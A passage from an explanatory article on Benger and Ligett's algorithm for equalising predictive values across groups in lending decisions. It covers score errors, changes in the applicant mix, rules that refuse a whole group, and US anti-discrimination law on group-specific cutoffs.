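The rule removes almost 90% of both gaps and adds about two errors per 1,000 people. Small gaps remain because the bins come from training data and don't fit the test set perfectly. The PPVs for men and women, averaged over all splits, differ by only 0.001. The average gap within a split is larger, at 0.005, because men have the higher PPV in some splits and women in others, and averaging the PPVs cancels these differences.

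This is the best evidence that the method works on new people, but Benger and Ligett calculated the rule using the share of test-set men and women in each bin (not their incomes). A bank that decides on applications as they arrive doesn't know this mix and would have to estimate it from past applicants.

### Errors in the scores and changes in the applicants

The PPV that the algorithm calculates for a group is the average score of the people it selects from that group. If every score is within ε of the true outcome rate, this average is within ε of the group's true PPV. The algorithm makes the calculated PPVs equal, so the true PPVs can differ by at most 2ε. The same argument applies to the FORs.

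The guarantee is weak for realistic errors. In the California data, the single cutoff has a PPV gap of 3.6 points. To guarantee a smaller gap, all 200 bins would need scores within 1.8 points of the truth. The worst case is unlikely, though, because it requires errors in opposite directions in the two groups that affect everyone selected.

Benger and Ligett tested this by adding random errors to the scores in an artificial example. They varied the maximum error from 1 to 10 points, with 100 runs for each maximum. The gaps were usually far below the bound, and accuracy stayed close to the best possible value of 0.724. They also calibrated the California scores on less data. With a tenth of the original amount, the gaps in PPV and FOR were still typically below one point.

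The bound doesn't cover changes in who applies. Under its best rule, the four-score bank lends to everyone in the low group who scores 0.8 and to 27% of those who score 0.6. If ten more people who score 0.8 apply from that group and the bank keeps the same rule, the group's PPV rises from 0.73 to 0.758, while the high group's stays at 0.73. Every score is still exactly right, but the decisions no longer satisfy sufficiency. To restore it, the bank would have to change applicants' chances of a loan because the mix of applicants had changed.

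### Rules that refuse a whole group

Sufficiency compares repayment rates among people who receive the same decision, so a bank can also satisfy it by refusing everyone in one group and only some of the other, whereas the trivial rule described earlier accepts everyone in the other group. Suppose the four-score bank lends to nobody in the low group. In the high group, it lends to all 50 people who score 0.8 and to 20 of the 30 who score 0.6. Of the 30 high-group applicants it refuses, 12 would have repaid, or 40%. That is also the low group's base rate, so refused applicants would have repaid at the same rate in both groups. Accepted applicants all come from the high group, so there is no low-group rate to compare with theirs.

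Benger and Ligett show that such rules can arise whenever the refused group's base rate lies between the other group's lowest and highest scores. This rule has a PPV of 0.743, the upper end of the range the algorithm searches, and the algorithm checks that endpoint too.

Refusing everyone in one group can even be the best rule. If lending to a defaulter costs the bank two and a third times as much as refusing a good borrower, the cost threshold is 0.7. Without a fairness constraint, the bank would lend to everyone who scores 0.8, which is ten people in the low group and 50 in the high group. Under full sufficiency, its most profitable choice is to refuse the whole low group. A law that only banned refusing an entire group wouldn't help much, because the bank could make almost the same profit by giving one or two loans in the low group.

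Adding groups makes sufficiency harder to satisfy, because the common PPV must be above every group's base rate. Suppose a third group applies to the four-score bank and 76% of its members would repay. The common PPV would then have to be above 0.76, but the first two groups can't share a PPV above 0.743, so no rule that both accepts and refuses people in every group can satisfy sufficiency.

A lender that protects each combination of race and sex has many groups. Benger and Ligett suggest that future work look for rules that minimize the differences in PPV and FOR between groups when equality cannot be achieved.

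### Why the rule has to know the group

The algorithm's rules use each person's group as well as the score. For the four-score bank, this is unavoidable, because no rule that gives everyone with the same score the same chance of selection can satisfy sufficiency.

The high group has five times as many people as the low group at a score of 0.8, one and a half times as many at 0.6, a third as many at 0.4 and a quarter as many at 0.2. Whatever chance of selection the bank gives each score, the people it selects from the high group will therefore have a higher average score than those it selects from the low group, unless everyone it selects has the same score. The same is true of the people it refuses. To equalise both rates, everyone the bank selects would need to share one score and everyone it refuses would need to share another, which is impossible with four scores.

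### US law on group-specific rules

US credit law prohibits such a rule for race and sex. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and its *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* bars lenders from considering race, color, religion, national origin or sex "in any aspect of a credit transaction", except where the law permits it.

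Lenders generally may not ask about these attributes. The CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* makes exceptions for purposes such as testing one's own compliance and monitoring mortgage lending. A mortgage lender may therefore have the data the algorithm needs. It could use them to check for unequal PPVs, but not to decide on an application.

Guessing an applicant's race from a name or address doesn't solve the problem. According to the CFPB, the law covers neutral criteria that act as proxies for protected characteristics, if the lender intends them to help or harm people with those characteristics. A rule that sets different cutoffs by guessed race seems to fit that description.

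Age is a partial exception. A statistically sound scoring system may use it, as long as applicants aged 62 or older do at least as well as younger ones. A lender could perhaps apply a sufficient rule to older and younger applicants if the rule favoured the older group. But a sufficient rule may give the group with the lower base rate a worse chance at the same score, as it does for the four-score bank. If older applicants repaid less often, such a rule would probably be illegal.

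In 2026 the CFPB further limited how lenders can take race or sex into account. Lenders could previously do so mainly through special purpose credit programs, which serve groups with particular needs. For-profit lenders may no longer use certain protected characteristics to define who is eligible for these programs, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* lists these characteristics as race, color, national origin and sex. GAO's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), dates the final rule to 22 April and its entry into force to 21 July.

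The new rule also removed the "effects test", under which a neutral policy could be discriminatory because of its unequal results. Lenders therefore have less reason under federal credit law to look for alternatives to a single cutoff. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups sued on 29 October to overturn these changes, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a statement from one of the organisations representing them. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes it as the second such case. A victory could restore the effects test and the older credit programs, but ordinary loan decisions would still have to ignore race and sex.

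Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, as published by the EEOC, which enforces it, makes it unlawful to "use different cutoff scores" on employment tests by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. It also bans adjusting scores or otherwise altering results on the same grounds, which would rule out a group-specific lottery. If a court decided that a model's score wasn't a "test", the law would still bar an employer from letting race or sex be a motivating factor in an employment practice.

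An employer with a single cutoff can still face a claim over its unequal effects, and must then show that the test is job-related and necessary for the business. It can't answer the claim by giving each group its own cutoff. Federal agencies are retreating from such claims. According to FindLaw, the Justice Department concluded in a June 2026 opinion that the long-standing guidelines on unequal effects rest on an unconstitutional reading of the law. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretation of the guidelines on selection tests. The agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Neither step affects the ban on different cutoffs, because that ban is part of the statute.

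Criminal justice law is slightly more permissive, at least about using sex. Wisconsin's Supreme Court approved separate risk tools for men and women because they make the assessments more accurate. That reasoning supports recalibrating the scores for each sex, but it gives much less support to a rule that starts from calibrated scores and gives up accuracy to equalise the labels.
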